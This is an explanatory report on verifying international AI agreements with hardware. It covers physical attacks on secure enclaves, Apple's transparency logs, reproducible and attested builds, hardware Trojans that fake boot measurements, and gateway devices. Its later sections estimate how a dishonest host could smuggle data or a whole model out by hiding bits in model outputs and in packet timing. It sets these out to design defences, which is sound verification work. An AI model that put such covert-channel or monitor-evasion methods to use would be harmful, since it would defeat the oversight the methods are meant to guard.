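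The makers say that physical attacks are outside their threat model, which is the list of attacks that a product should withstand. Responding to two earlier physical attacks, Intel said its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and does not protect the data against alteration or replay. It recommended an additional protection, available on newer processors, against one of the two attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the latest research did not change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside its threat model. AMD has sometimes gone further than its threat model requires. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for several series of server processors, against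 another attack that requires physical access.

This policy is reasonable for cloud computing, because customers can choose a cloud company that guards its buildings, and the company would lose business if its employees attacked the machines. Intel therefore advises those who rely on attestation to find out how well the machines are physically protected, and notes that owners can use certificates to show which machines are theirs.

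Treaty verification must account for physical attacks, because the party being checked also guards the building. Proof that a server belongs to the host state's own data centre would reassure a cloud customer, but it would only show a foreign verifier that the state being checked has physical access to the server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accordingly assumes adversaries that are "well-resourced state actors".

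Since no chip is likely to withstand such adversaries, Ansari argues that treaty hardware should aim to reveal tampering rather than prevent it, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's verification does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests adding enclosures around the servers or tamper-evident video cameras. Inspectors could also visit data centres and count the chips, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says could begin immediately if states allowed the access. But cameras and electronic seals on the host's territory also have firmware and keys, so the verifier has to ask the same questions about them as about the servers.

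Seals also reveal tampering only when someone inspects them. If inspectors find a seal intact on 1 March and broken on 1 June, they do not know when the host opened the server. The verifier would have to treat every report from those three months as unreliable and stop accepting the chip's device key. More frequent inspections would shorten the period in doubt but would give foreign inspectors more access to the data centre.

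## Published builds and public logs of released software

Even if nobody has physically tampered with a server and it records every program it starts, it sends the verifier only hashes of those programs. A hash is useful only to someone who knows which source code produced it. A vendor can make that link public by listing every release in an append-only transparency log and publishing source code that outsiders can compile to the same hash. Apple built a large cloud service around such a log, although it publishes only part of the source code.

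### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

iPhones and Macs send AI requests that are too demanding for the device itself to servers that Apple calls Private Cloud Compute. These servers have to read a request in order to answer it, so encryption alone can't hide it from whoever runs them. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, written for the system's introduction in 2024, promises that only the user can see the data, and that even Apple's administrators cannot. The user's device therefore acts as the verifier, and Apple is the party it checks.

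A request works as follows.

1. Before Apple uses a new software release, it enters the measurements of all the code in the log.
2. A server starts under secure boot. It runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that particular server, and nobody can add code while it runs. A security processor inside the chip holds the private key for decrypting requests and never releases it.
3. The user's device asks for servers. The computer that distributes the work offers a small group of them without knowing who is asking.
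4. The device checks each server's certificate and attested measurements. It then looks for a release in the log with the same measurements.
5. If it finds one, it encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it. A server without a match receives nothing.
6. The server answers and deletes the user's data.

A company could also publish its reference values as an ordinary signed list, as NVIDIA does. It could then give one customer a list with an extra entry, or delete the entry later, and a customer who has only one copy would not notice.

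### How a log exposes a secret build

Logs of this kind usually combine the hashes of their entries in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. For a log with four entries, whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, the calculation is

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)
h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)
R₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

The log's operator signs the root R₄ and gives it to anyone who asks. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator sends h₄ and h₁₂. The recipient hashes the entry, repeats the calculation and checks that the result is R₄. A proof for a log with a million entries needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

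When the operator adds a fifth entry, the new root is

R₅ = H(R₄ ‖ h₅)

Someone who kept R₄ can check this equation after receiving h₅. If the operator had changed or deleted one of the first four entries, it could not find an h₅ that makes the equation true.

Suppose a government orders the company to prepare a special build that copies users' requests. The company can handle the log in four ways.

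| What the company does | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Leaves the build out of the log | Devices send no data to servers that run it |
| Enters it like any other release | Everyone can see the entry, and researchers expect the software to follow |
| Enters it and deletes it later | The new root does not extend the roots that others kept |
| Shows one user a separate copy of the log with the extra entry | That user's root differs from everyone else's |

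Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of entering it in its public log, or sooner if the related software updates come out first. Under the same rule, a company could log a hostile build on 1 March and wait until 30 May to publish it. Until then, every device would trust the build, while outsiders could see only its hash. A treaty could require publication before any chip runs the software, with an exception for urgent repairs.

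The separate copy is harder to catch, because someone has to compare the roots that different users receive. Apple's devices rely on other companies' public logs of the certificates that identify websites, and Apple forbids those companies to show different parties conflicting versions of a log. According to the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft standard for such logs, anyone who holds a log's signed promise to include a certificate can later demand proof that the log included it.

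Apple also makes it difficult to direct one person's requests to a compromised server. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and the computer that assigns servers has no information that identifies the user. An attacker would have to compromise a large part of the system to be sure of reaching a particular person. Treaty monitoring would lose most of this protection because the monitored chips are in known buildings, so a vendor state would know exactly where to install its special version.

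### What Apple still controls

The log limits what Apple can do secretly with its signing key. Apple nevertheless

- signs all the software that its own servers run,
- designs their chips, including the first code,
- certifies the servers' keys,
- publishes the log,
- writes the software on the user's device that checks the log, and
- chooses which source code to release.

These include all four powers described in the opening section. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security company, concludes that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. A government that could give Apple orders could demand a certificate for a false server set up to look as if it runs a published release. It might then not need a special build, and the software log would contain no trace of the false server.

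To guard against false servers, Apple photographs the components of each server in high resolution before sealing it, and several teams check the machine again in the data centre while an outside observer watches. The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over this process from May 2025 to April 2026, and Apple (2026) has published the examination. These measures work best against thieves, suppliers and dishonest employees. They are weaker against a court order, which could bind both Apple and its American auditor.

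Outsiders mostly receive binaries, not source code. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers list the releases, check the log's consistency, download the binaries and start them in a simulated server on a Mac. Researchers can thus confirm that a measurement belongs to a particular file, but to learn what the file does they have to analyse machine code, except for the security-critical parts whose source code Apple releases.

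In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, as MacRumors reported in *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additions that would also help a treaty. Apple keeps an append-only record of all the Google hardware in the system, so a false server would need an entry there too. Attestation must also rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any part that could leak user data if compromised. The hardware comes from Intel, NVIDIA and Google, which are all American, whereas rival states would want the two roots to come from different jurisdictions. Apple says its devices will still trust only software that Apple has approved.

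### How often outsiders can rebuild published software

A log can show that everyone received the same binary, but outsiders who want to know what the binary does also need the source code and a reproducible build that connects it to the binary. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this works for programs in trusted execution environments, the isolated areas that Intel and AMD processors provide for confidential computing. Users of these programs are supposed to compare a measurement with known code, so one would expect their developers to take more care than most.

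The researchers started with 232 projects from a public list on GitHub and 35 products from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. They removed inactive projects, products that did not really use the technology and products that customers could buy only after contacting the seller, which left 115. For each project that published both its source code and a reference (a measurement or a finished binary), they compiled the latest release themselves and compared the result with the reference. When this failed, they asked the developers for help.

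| Stage | Projects |
|---|---|
| In the sample | 115 |
| Published both source code and a reference | 27 |
| Compiled without help | 25 |
| Measurement matched, using public instructions alone | 7 |
| Measurement matched after help from the developers | 3 more |

Outsiders could therefore rebuild ten of the 115 projects (8.7 per cent), or 37 per cent of the 27 that published what a rebuild requires.

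Many of the causes the researchers identified were small. A rebuilt copy of Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework matched the official release only if the source code was in the same directory as on the developers' machine. The instructions for Gramine, a tool for running ordinary programs in Intel's environments, named the Linux distribution Ubuntu, but the developers had built the official release on Debian. The design of other projects made a matching rebuild impossible. The version of the database MongoDB in the sample creates a new certificate each time someone compiles it, and the processor's measurement includes that certificate. For 11 of the 17 failures, the developers never replied and the cause is still unknown.

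The choice of build tool seems to affect whether outsiders can rebuild a project. Among the 84 non-academic projects, outsiders could rebuild three of the seven that used a tool such as Nix, which can fix every input by its hash, but only three of the 57 that named no build system. The difference is statistically significant, but it comes from very few projects.

Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 maintainers of projects that use SGX, Intel's oldest technology of this kind. Only one treated reproducibility as a priority. Six complained that they did not control their whole build environment, because other teams or outside suppliers maintained parts of it. Five mentioned irregularities such as compilation timestamps, which many tools write into the binary. Four cited a lack of awareness, and four cited the complexity of the technology. One said companies "know this is a problem, but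 they don't care about this". Another said that customers like the idea but settle for ticking a box once they learn how much work verification takes.

One maintainer also warned that because Caliptra's fixes are public, attackers can learn of a flaw from the source code before users have installed the fix.

The interviewees were volunteers from 62 people invited. More than four fifths of the projects use SGX, which usually protects a single program, and firmware for an AI accelerator would be larger and harder to rebuild. But size does not seem to be decisive, because outsiders could rebuild four of the 15 projects for AMD's newer technology, which protects a whole virtual machine, compared with six of the 95 for SGX. One interviewee, however, thought that reproducibility was practically unattainable for technologies that protect a whole virtual machine.

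The interviewees reported modest effort. One project assigned an employee to the problem for five or six weeks, and another devoted perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of its development effort to it over the years. The low rate therefore reflects what customers ask for more than what vendors could do. Treaty parties could make a complete, documented build environment a condition of approving any firmware.

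### Hardware that vouches for the build

An attested build is meant for software that outsiders cannot rebuild. The developer compiles the program inside a protected virtual machine, and the processor signs a statement of the build's inputs and outputs. In *Kettle*, Arko and Asad (2026) describe such a system from their company, Confidential.ai.

1. The developer fixes the version of the source code and the hash of every outside component. Kettle combines the hashes of all the inputs, including the compiler, into a single root, much as a transparency log does with its entries.
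2. The build computer starts a new virtual machine whose memory its operator cannot read. The processor measures this machine as it starts.
3. Kettle runs inside the virtual machine. It fetches the inputs, stops if a hash is wrong, compiles the program and hashes the result.
4. It writes a record of the inputs, the tools and the hashes of the output.
5. The processor signs an attestation report that contains the virtual machine's measurement, the hash of the record and a random number from whoever requested the build.

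A verifier checks the processor's signature, confirms that the measurement belongs to a known release of Kettle, and compares the hashes of the record and the binary. This takes little time and works even if the compiler wrote the date into the file.

The verifier must still recognize Kettle itself, so Arko and Asad make its virtual machine reproducible, which lets anyone compile it and calculate its measurement. This one build can then support any number of non-reproducible builds.

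But a verifier can rely on the attestation report only if it trusts the company that endorses the processor's key. Arko and Asad list AMD, Intel and their signing keys among the things a user must trust. If the United States ordered AMD to certify a false key, whoever held that key could sign a false record linking a hostile binary to the published source code, and every check would pass. Arko and Asad also exclude physical attacks by the build computer's operator from their threat model. Attacks such as TEE.fail have extracted keys of this kind, so a verifier could not accept an attested build from a computer controlled by the state it was checking.

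If each state builds the program on its own hardware, neither can show that the other's binary came from the same source unless the build is reproducible. A reproducible build gives both states the same file, so they do not have to trust a processor maker. During urgent repairs, the parties might still accept an attested build provisionally, perhaps for two weeks, while each rebuilds the program.

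### Reference values that rivals make together

Treaty parties may not trust the company that designed a device to say what its measurements should be. For this case, an appendix to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that both sides create the reference values together. The idea resembles the joint production of warhead detectors, except that the parties produce a list of hashes.

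Two states could do this in one session.

1. Their engineers agree on the exact source code, the compiler and all the settings.
2. Each team compiles the code on computers that it bought itself.
3. The teams compare the hashes. If these differ, they look for the cause before going any further.
4. Both sides sign the hash together with the source code's version, and each takes home copies of everything.
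5. They enter the signed hash in a log, of which each side keeps its own copy.

The verifier can then compare attestation reports with this list instead of the vendor's. If a dispute arises later, a third state can repeat step 2.

Both teams have to use the same compiler to get the same hash, so if someone has hidden a backdoor in it, both will produce the same compromised binary and sign its hash. They can reduce this risk by compiling the compiler from source code with two unrelated older compilers. The two resulting compilers will usually differ as files, but they should behave identically. If the teams then use each of them to compile the compiler's source code again, the outputs should match exactly. A backdoor would go unnoticed only if it were present in both of the older compilers.

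If a vendor refuses to release its source code, the parties could start a sample chip in a laboratory with both sides present, record its measurements and adopt them as the reference values. A matching report from a chip in the field would show that it runs the same firmware as the sample, but not what that firmware does. Comparing measurements would still expose a special version for one country, unless the sample contained it too.

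Making the list together removes the vendor's power over reference values but leaves its other powers, including control of the first code, intact.

### Two devices that must each recognize the other

Treaty devices may also have to check one another. Suppose two states each run a device that counts computation, and the devices, A and B, exchange confidential totals. Each device should send its total only after confirming that the other runs the agreed software. They cannot do this by storing each other's software hashes, because adding B's hash to A's software changes A's hash. Engineers would then have to update the copy of A's hash in B's software, which changes B's hash, and the updates would never end.

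With a for A's hash, b for B's, and "codeA" and "codeB" for the remaining software, the engineers need values that satisfy

a = H(codeA ‖ b)
b = H(codeB ‖ a)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives a = H(codeA ‖ H(codeB ‖ a)). With SHA-256, nobody knows a better way to find such an a than trying values, which would take on the order of 2²⁵⁶ attempts. If the hash function behaves randomly, there is also about a 37 per cent chance that no solution exists.

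*Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) avoids the circle by storing no hashes. Each device contains the material to reconstruct the other's source code, and calculates the hash from that code when needed. The theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, implies that for any task that uses a program's own source code, it is possible to write a program that reconstructs its own code and performs the task. The best-known examples are programs that print their own source code. An extended version of the theorem covers groups of programs that refer to one another.

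Imamura's software generator gives every device the same block of data, d. It contains the part of the program specific to A, the part specific to B and the common instructions for assembling a complete program. The programs then have the form

program A = common code ‖ "A" ‖ d ‖ part for A
program B = common code ‖ "B" ‖ d ‖ part for B

To reconstruct program B, device A copies the common code and B's part from d, then inserts its own copy of d. The block d doesn't have to contain itself or any hash, so changing one device never starts an endless series of corrections. Device A then compiles program B, calculates the hash that B's attestation report should contain, and compares it with the hash in the report. Device B checks device A in the same way.

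The compilation has to be reproducible, or A would calculate a hash that no genuine copy of B reports. Imamura tested this with two small programs in Nitro Enclaves, the isolated virtual machines of Amazon's cloud. Each took just under seven seconds to rebuild the other and derive its reference values, compared with less than a tenth of a second to reconstruct the source code and hash it. A larger program would take longer. The enclaves calculated the values but did not exchange attestation reports.

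With this method, an update to either device changes the hashes of both, so neither state can update its device alone. Rival states may welcome this as a safeguard, but it also lets one state delay the other's repairs. Each device contains the other's complete source code, so the method doesn't suit a state that wants to keep its code secret. The method also adds no protection against the hardware's makers. As Imamura notes, each check is only as reliable as the isolation technology it uses, including the certificates for the devices' keys.

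Imamura compares it with several simpler arrangements. Amazon has proposed a notary service that stores reference values once K of N authorized people have approved them, but the devices must trust the notary. Alternatively, all devices could run the same program, with a setting that selects each one's role, and each would expect the others to report the same measurement as its own. That seems the most practical choice for two states that write the software together anyway, although every device has to contain the code for all the roles.

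### Who does the comparing

Machines can compare a hash with a list, as Apple's devices do before each request. But for the list to be useful, people have to rebuild each release, read the source code, check that all parties see the same log, and decide what to do when something does not match. The IETF's draft standard leaves that decision to whoever finds the problem.

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) distinguishes three levels of transparency by who reviews the software: the company itself, an outside party or the wider community. Most users will never review it themselves, which Wilde and colleagues consider acceptable if a few skilled people do so and publish their results. Apple offers rewards to researchers who find flaws in its servers, but this does not oblige anyone to look, and it pays nothing for confirming that a release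 is sound. The PKfail flaw lasted 12 years even though the firmware was public.

If nobody rebuilds the published software and checks the logs, the measurements lose most of their value. Until someone else rebuilds the software and gets the same hash, the hash is only the vendor's claim about its own software. A vendor could also show one country a separate log for years if nobody compared the root hashes. The old entries would still help investigators later, which might deter a government from cheating, but it would have little to fear if it knew that nobody read the log.

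A treaty can expose a failure to review firmware by making rejection the default for unreviewed releases. For instance, the verifier could approve a firmware hash only if k of n parties voted for it, and count a party's vote only if that party had published the hash from its own rebuild. If nobody reviewed a release, chips running it would fail their checks, and the operators would complain within days. The rule would need a deadline for reviewers and a budget for engineers on every side. If only one state could afford to rebuild the firmware, the others would be relying on that state's word instead of the vendor's.

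## Verification designs that need no jointly trusted chip

Secure boot and measured boot both assume that a chip's circuits work as designed. Engineers from every treaty party can rebuild the firmware and agree on its hash, but a hidden change to the silicon could still make the chip run or report something else. Some researchers therefore propose verifying AI agreements without any chip that all parties must trust.

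### What a hidden circuit could do

A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip. A Trojan that targets secure boot would sit in the part of the chip that checks signatures. It could make the chip accept a second signing key that appears in no fuse or document, or accept any firmware file that contains a certain 128-bit number. Nobody would find this number by trial and error, because there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities. As with attacks on the power supply, requiring more signatures doesn't help.

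An attacker could defeat measured boot by placing the Trojan in the circuit that calculates hashes. Suppose the published firmware has the hash h and a special version has the hash h′. The altered circuit calculates every hash correctly, except that it outputs h whenever the result should be h′. When the chip runs the special version, it signs a report containing h with its genuine device key. The log matches the registers, and every check the verifier makes succeeds. A Trojan could also make the chip's random number generator predictable. If the chip generates its own device key, the attacker could then work out the key and sign reports as that chip on any computer.

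The vendor state and the state where the chip is made have the best opportunities to insert a hardware Trojan. According to NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), Trojans are mainly a risk in the early stages of design and manufacture. The host state usually receives the chip only after those stages.

Some changes to a chip are almost invisible. Schneier on Security's *Adding Backdoors at the Chip Level* (2018) reprints the abstract of a paper on Trojans that alter only the dopants, the traces of other elements that determine how each transistor conducts. Such a Trojan adds no parts and leaves the layout unchanged. According to the abstract, nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice. The evidence for the threat therefore comes from researchers' demonstrations, though a Trojan that worked as intended would not have been reported.

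### Looking for changes in finished chips

A laboratory can open a chip or test it from the outside. *COVERT* (2026) tests commercial processors, whose designs are secret, from the outside. It uses a language model to write programs that cause rare events inside the processor, in case one of them triggers a Trojan. These tests would almost certainly miss a Trojan that waits for a secret 128-bit number. *COVERT* describes high-confidence checking of these processors as an unmet need.

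Opening the chip gives stronger evidence. All About Circuits describes an experiment in which a "red team" made small changes to the layouts of chips from the 28, 40, 65 and 90 nanometre manufacturing generations. A "blue team" then photographed the chips with an electron microscope and compared the images with the design files. Becker, one of the researchers, told the trade fair COMPAMED that they missed three of the six changes on the 28-nanometre chip. Better image processing or a better microscope might have revealed them, but today's AI accelerators have much finer features and would be harder to check. Becker added that the method requires parts of the design plans and is so expensive that it is worthwhile only when there is already a concrete suspicion.

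*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) surveys ways of detecting such changes, from design to manufacture, and concludes that no single technique provides enough protection. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for the chips whose compromise would do the most harm. A treaty's monitoring chips would presumably be among these. The paper also suggests that neutral third parties carry out the checks, and it suggests ways for companies to share manufacturing data without revealing their secrets.

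### The odds of catching an altered chip

Since scanning destroys the chip, a laboratory can only scan a sample. If a share p of all the chips contains a Trojan and the laboratory picks n chips at random, the chance that at least one of them is altered is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95.1 per cent. The result hardly depends on the total number of chips, so 300 scans give about the same assurance for a million chips as for 30,000.

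The calculation assumes that the laboratory always recognizes an altered chip. If it recognizes only half of them, as with the changes to the 28-nanometre chip, the odds of detection are lower.

| Share of chips altered | Caught by 300 scans, if every scan works | Caught by 300 scans, if half of them work |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 1.5% |

The last column is still optimistic because it is calculated as if the result of each scan were independent of the others. If the laboratory's microscope cannot see a certain kind of change, scanning more chips will not reveal it.

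Sampling also fails if every chip contains the Trojan and the reference design is suspect. The laboratory then has nothing to recognize the Trojan by, because all the samples look alike and, if the vendor put the Trojan into the layout files, they match those files too. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, an essay from the cryptocurrency research company Flashbots, therefore treats finding a trustworthy blueprint as a separate problem from inspecting the chip. It also raises the question of why anybody who wasn't in the laboratory should believe the result.

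A sketch on Flashbots' forum, *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, offers a partial answer. The organizers register every chip in a batch, optionally add decoys (chips they have altered on purpose), and shuffle the batch with a public random number. If inspectors miss the decoys, their method doesn't work. The sketch leaves open how to stop an inspector from falsely claiming to have found a Trojan, since it may be impossible to prove which chip was inspected once it has been taken apart. Decoys also don't help if the chip's blueprint is itself suspect.

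### Moving the checks off the AI chip

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that these problems are worst when the AI chip verifies its own work. Improving the chip's security may then delay the chip or change its supply chain, and its maker has commercial reasons to avoid both. Fixing flaws might mean replacing millions of chips. A separate monitoring device can be simpler, and the parties can replace it without changing the AI chips.

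If one side builds a verification device, the other side has to trust it, and if both build it together, both have to trust the factory. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) avoids this by letting each side build its own processors and watch what the other side's processors send. Simmons's seismic station, which had one signing unit from each side, followed a similar principle.

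Their "Secure Gateway Device" sits on the connection between an AI data centre and the outside world and records a hash of everything that passes through. The operator, whom this section treats as one party with the host state, must later be able to explain any hash the verifier picks. If somebody sent out a model produced by a hidden training run, the operator would have no innocent explanation for that traffic.

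A user's request to an AI model and the model's answer pass through the gateway as follows.

1. The request arrives encrypted, and the data centre decrypts it as usual.
2. A processor called an "active warden" overwrites the parts of each data packet that a sender could use to hide messages. It then holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
3. The verifier's hash processor hashes the contents of the packets in groups. The AI chips compute the answer, which passes through the gateway in the same way on its way out.
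4. The hashes travel to the verifier through a glass fibre. The host keeps the data behind them.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. For each one, the host takes the original data to a separate secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that the result has the same hash.

The verifier needs few checks. If the host has misreported 0.1 per cent of the records, a verifier who checks 3,200 records at random has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one misreported record, however much data has passed through.

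### How each side watches the other

The gateway's most important parts are optical splitters, pieces of fused glass fibre that send some of the light in one fibre into another. They contain no electronics, so neither side can hide a program in one. They give each side an exact copy of what the other side's device sends.

| Part | Whose it is | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash processor | Verifier's | The host receives a copy of every hash, recalculates it from its own data and sees that nothing else leaves |
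| Re-timer, which forwards the hashes at regular intervals | Host's | The verifier's hash processor receives a copy of the output and checks that the hashes are unchanged |
| Random number devices | One from each side | Each side commits to its number before it sees the other's |
| Active warden | Shared | Both sides see its output and compare it with the agreed random numbers |

The re-timer prevents the verifier's processor from sending secrets in the exact timing or shape of its light signals. The warden similarly replaces numbers that a sender could use to hide messages in packets. For example, the sender can largely choose each packet's port number. A sender that switches between ports 5000 and 5001 transmits one hidden bit with each connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections per second. The replacements must be random because attackers could predict numbers generated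 by a fixed rule and use them to take over connections. If one side chose the replacements alone, it could hide messages in them.

The two sides therefore produce each number together.

1. Each device chooses a random number and sends the other a commitment, such as a hash, which fixes the number without revealing it.
2. Both devices reveal their numbers, and each checks the other's against the commitment.
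3. They combine the numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101.

The result is random if at least one of the two numbers is random. The devices prepare many of these numbers in advance, so packets don't have to wait for them.

The hashes could reveal secrets to the verifier. Language models produce text in tokens (words or parts of words), and a typical model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered only one token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities beforehand and read every answer. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing about 100 packets together.

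### Hidden messages that remain

Even with the warden, a dishonest host could smuggle some information out. Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much it could smuggle out of a cluster of 200,000 GPUs.

| Where the message hides | Estimated capacity | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model's answers | 40 megabits per second | Make computations exactly repeatable |
| The number of packets in each 10-millisecond interval | 19 bits per interval on a 100-gigabit link | Send a fixed number of packets for each connection |
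| Pretended hardware failures | About 1 kilobit per day | Watch for unusual failure rates |

The order of packets from different connections could carry far more information than the number of packets, so the warden would also put the connections in a fixed order.

The model's answers are by far the largest gap. A language model normally chooses each token partly at random. The host can record the random seed so that an auditor can repeat the choice, but rounding differs slightly between runs, so the auditor has to tolerate some deviations. A cheating host could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bit in each token. At 2,000 tokens per second per GPU, a host that controls every answer of a fully occupied cluster could send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Even at a hundredth of that rate, it would take less than a year.

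The remedy is to remove the rounding differences. Several groups have shown that models can answer identically every time under fixed conditions, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published software for this with one of its large models in April 2026. The host would have to record those conditions, such as the software version and which requests the GPUs processed together.

The gateway also doesn't limit hidden messages into the data centre, because users can write whatever they like in their requests. It stops the results of a hidden computation from leaving, but not the computation itself. A secret training run whose result stays inside would need other monitoring, as would a computation whose result is a single yes or no.

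### Guards and three sets of computers

Someone also has to make sure that the gateway is the only way out and that the facility that repeats computations doesn't leak the host's data. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, describes a whole system around such network monitors. It assumes that each side is a government working together with all its companies.

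The system relies on physical access control instead of tamper-proof chips. Both sides continuously watch who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. They also watch the cables, the perimeter and any suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors occasionally examine a random selection of splitters and other optical parts, and can take them to a laboratory. The inspectors don't check chips for Trojans. Cankaya would have each side treat every chip as untrusted unless its own country made and assembled it.

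The verifier's checks take place inside the data centre, so that confidential data never leaves. They run on at least three small clusters of computers, one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster repeats the computation being verified and checks whether it followed the rules. Optical fibres feed the same data to all the clusters and allow nothing else in or out. A result leaves only if the clusters agree, and by default it contains little more than the list of hashes they checked. If they disagree, an investigation begins.

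Repeating an AI computation takes a fast chip, which perhaps neither side can make itself. Cankaya therefore splits each cluster into a small trusted device and an ordinary AI accelerator. The trusted device sends the accelerator the inputs but not the answer that the host has claimed, then compares the accelerator's answer with the claimed one. Even a compromised accelerator can pass only by computing correctly, because it never receives the claimed answer and so can't copy it.

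A cheating government would have to defeat the verifier's monitors and the clusters together, every time, without leaving a trace. Cankaya borrows an argument from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. The chance of detection may be lower than it looks, because a government can practise on a replica of the system. The argument also requires that a mismatch counts as evidence of cheating. But a mismatch may come from a faulty memory chip or a mistake in the audit software as well as from a forbidden computation. If harmless mismatches are common, a cheating host can pass off its own as a malfunction. Cankaya acknowledges this and leaves the procedure for settling such cases to the parties.

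### Where firmware checks still matter

These designs make the AI chip's firmware much less important. The vendor can still sign a special version for the monitored GPUs, but the verifier doesn't rely on the GPUs' reports and only needs to know that the declared work explains the traffic. Foreign GPUs also become less dangerous to the host, since a backdoor would have to get its data past the same gateway. A kill switch could still work, because an outsider might hide the command in an ordinary request.

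However, the monitoring devices also have firmware. The gateway's processors would probably be field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. This makes a Trojan harder to plant, because the factory can't know what the chip will later do. But most FPGAs load their configuration from memory each time they start, so anyone who can alter the stored configuration can change what the device does.

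The verifier can protect its hash processor with secure boot and measured boot under its own keys. It would then hold all four powers over the device, from signing the firmware to writing the first code. The host wouldn't need to share any of these powers, because it checks the device's output. The host would protect its re-timer in the same way. But the verifier's device is in the host's building, where the host could try to extract the device's keys, so the guards and cameras protect the firmware checks as well as the cables.

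Both sides still need to approve the programs that judge whether a computation followed the rules. In Cankaya's system, the small trusted devices can check that host and verifier have both signed a program before anyone uses it. This is k-of-n approval with k = n = 2, so either side can block a new version. Since each side's own device makes the check, a Trojan in one side's device can't force a program on the other side.

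Each side must still trust its own chips, which is hard even for rich countries. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) concludes that as long as foreign companies lead in chipmaking, the US military can have "trusted" chips or the most advanced chips, but no chip that is both. Simple monitoring devices can use older technology, which helps the United States and China. A state without chip factories would have no device it could trust by this standard and would have to borrow one from an ally.

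### Cost and missing demonstrations

The equipment appears to be cheap compared with an AI data centre. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would send out at most 1,260 petabytes in a year. Hard disks to store one copy would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the price of such a cluster. The verifier's hashes would add at most 200 petabytes. More efficient packaging could reduce both figures by a factor of 100 or more. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

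This leaves out guards, inspectors and the three audit clusters, which may well cost more than the disks. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a system only if it costs less than 10 per cent of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the audit clusters. They let the host convince the verifier that a computation produced a certain result without showing the data. In one experiment, a single GPU took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent sure that the host had misreported less than 0.028 per cent of a 200,000-GPU cluster's answers. For now, these proofs cannot reproduce an AI chip's rounding exactly.

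Nobody had built the gateway when Cankaya and colleagues published its design. They had simulated the warden in software at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits. Other researchers have run a warden at full speed on a commercial network switch, but that switch is itself a chip made by one company, and Cankaya knows of no warden built into an FPGA's circuits. Nobody has shown how to install and power the devices securely, or how one side's device could raise an alarm that the other side can't suppress.

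Most of the work so far concerns running AI models for users, not training them. During training, thousands of GPUs exchange far more data with one another than they send outside. The verifier could put the whole training cluster behind one gateway, but it would then see little of what happens inside. It could instead monitor the internal links, but this is expensive at their speed. Cankaya suggests sampling those links at random, and an engineering company is testing whether splitters work on them.

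The designs also cover only data centres that the host has declared. Finding undeclared ones requires satellite images, records of chip sales or other intelligence, which checks on firmware or network traffic cannot replace.
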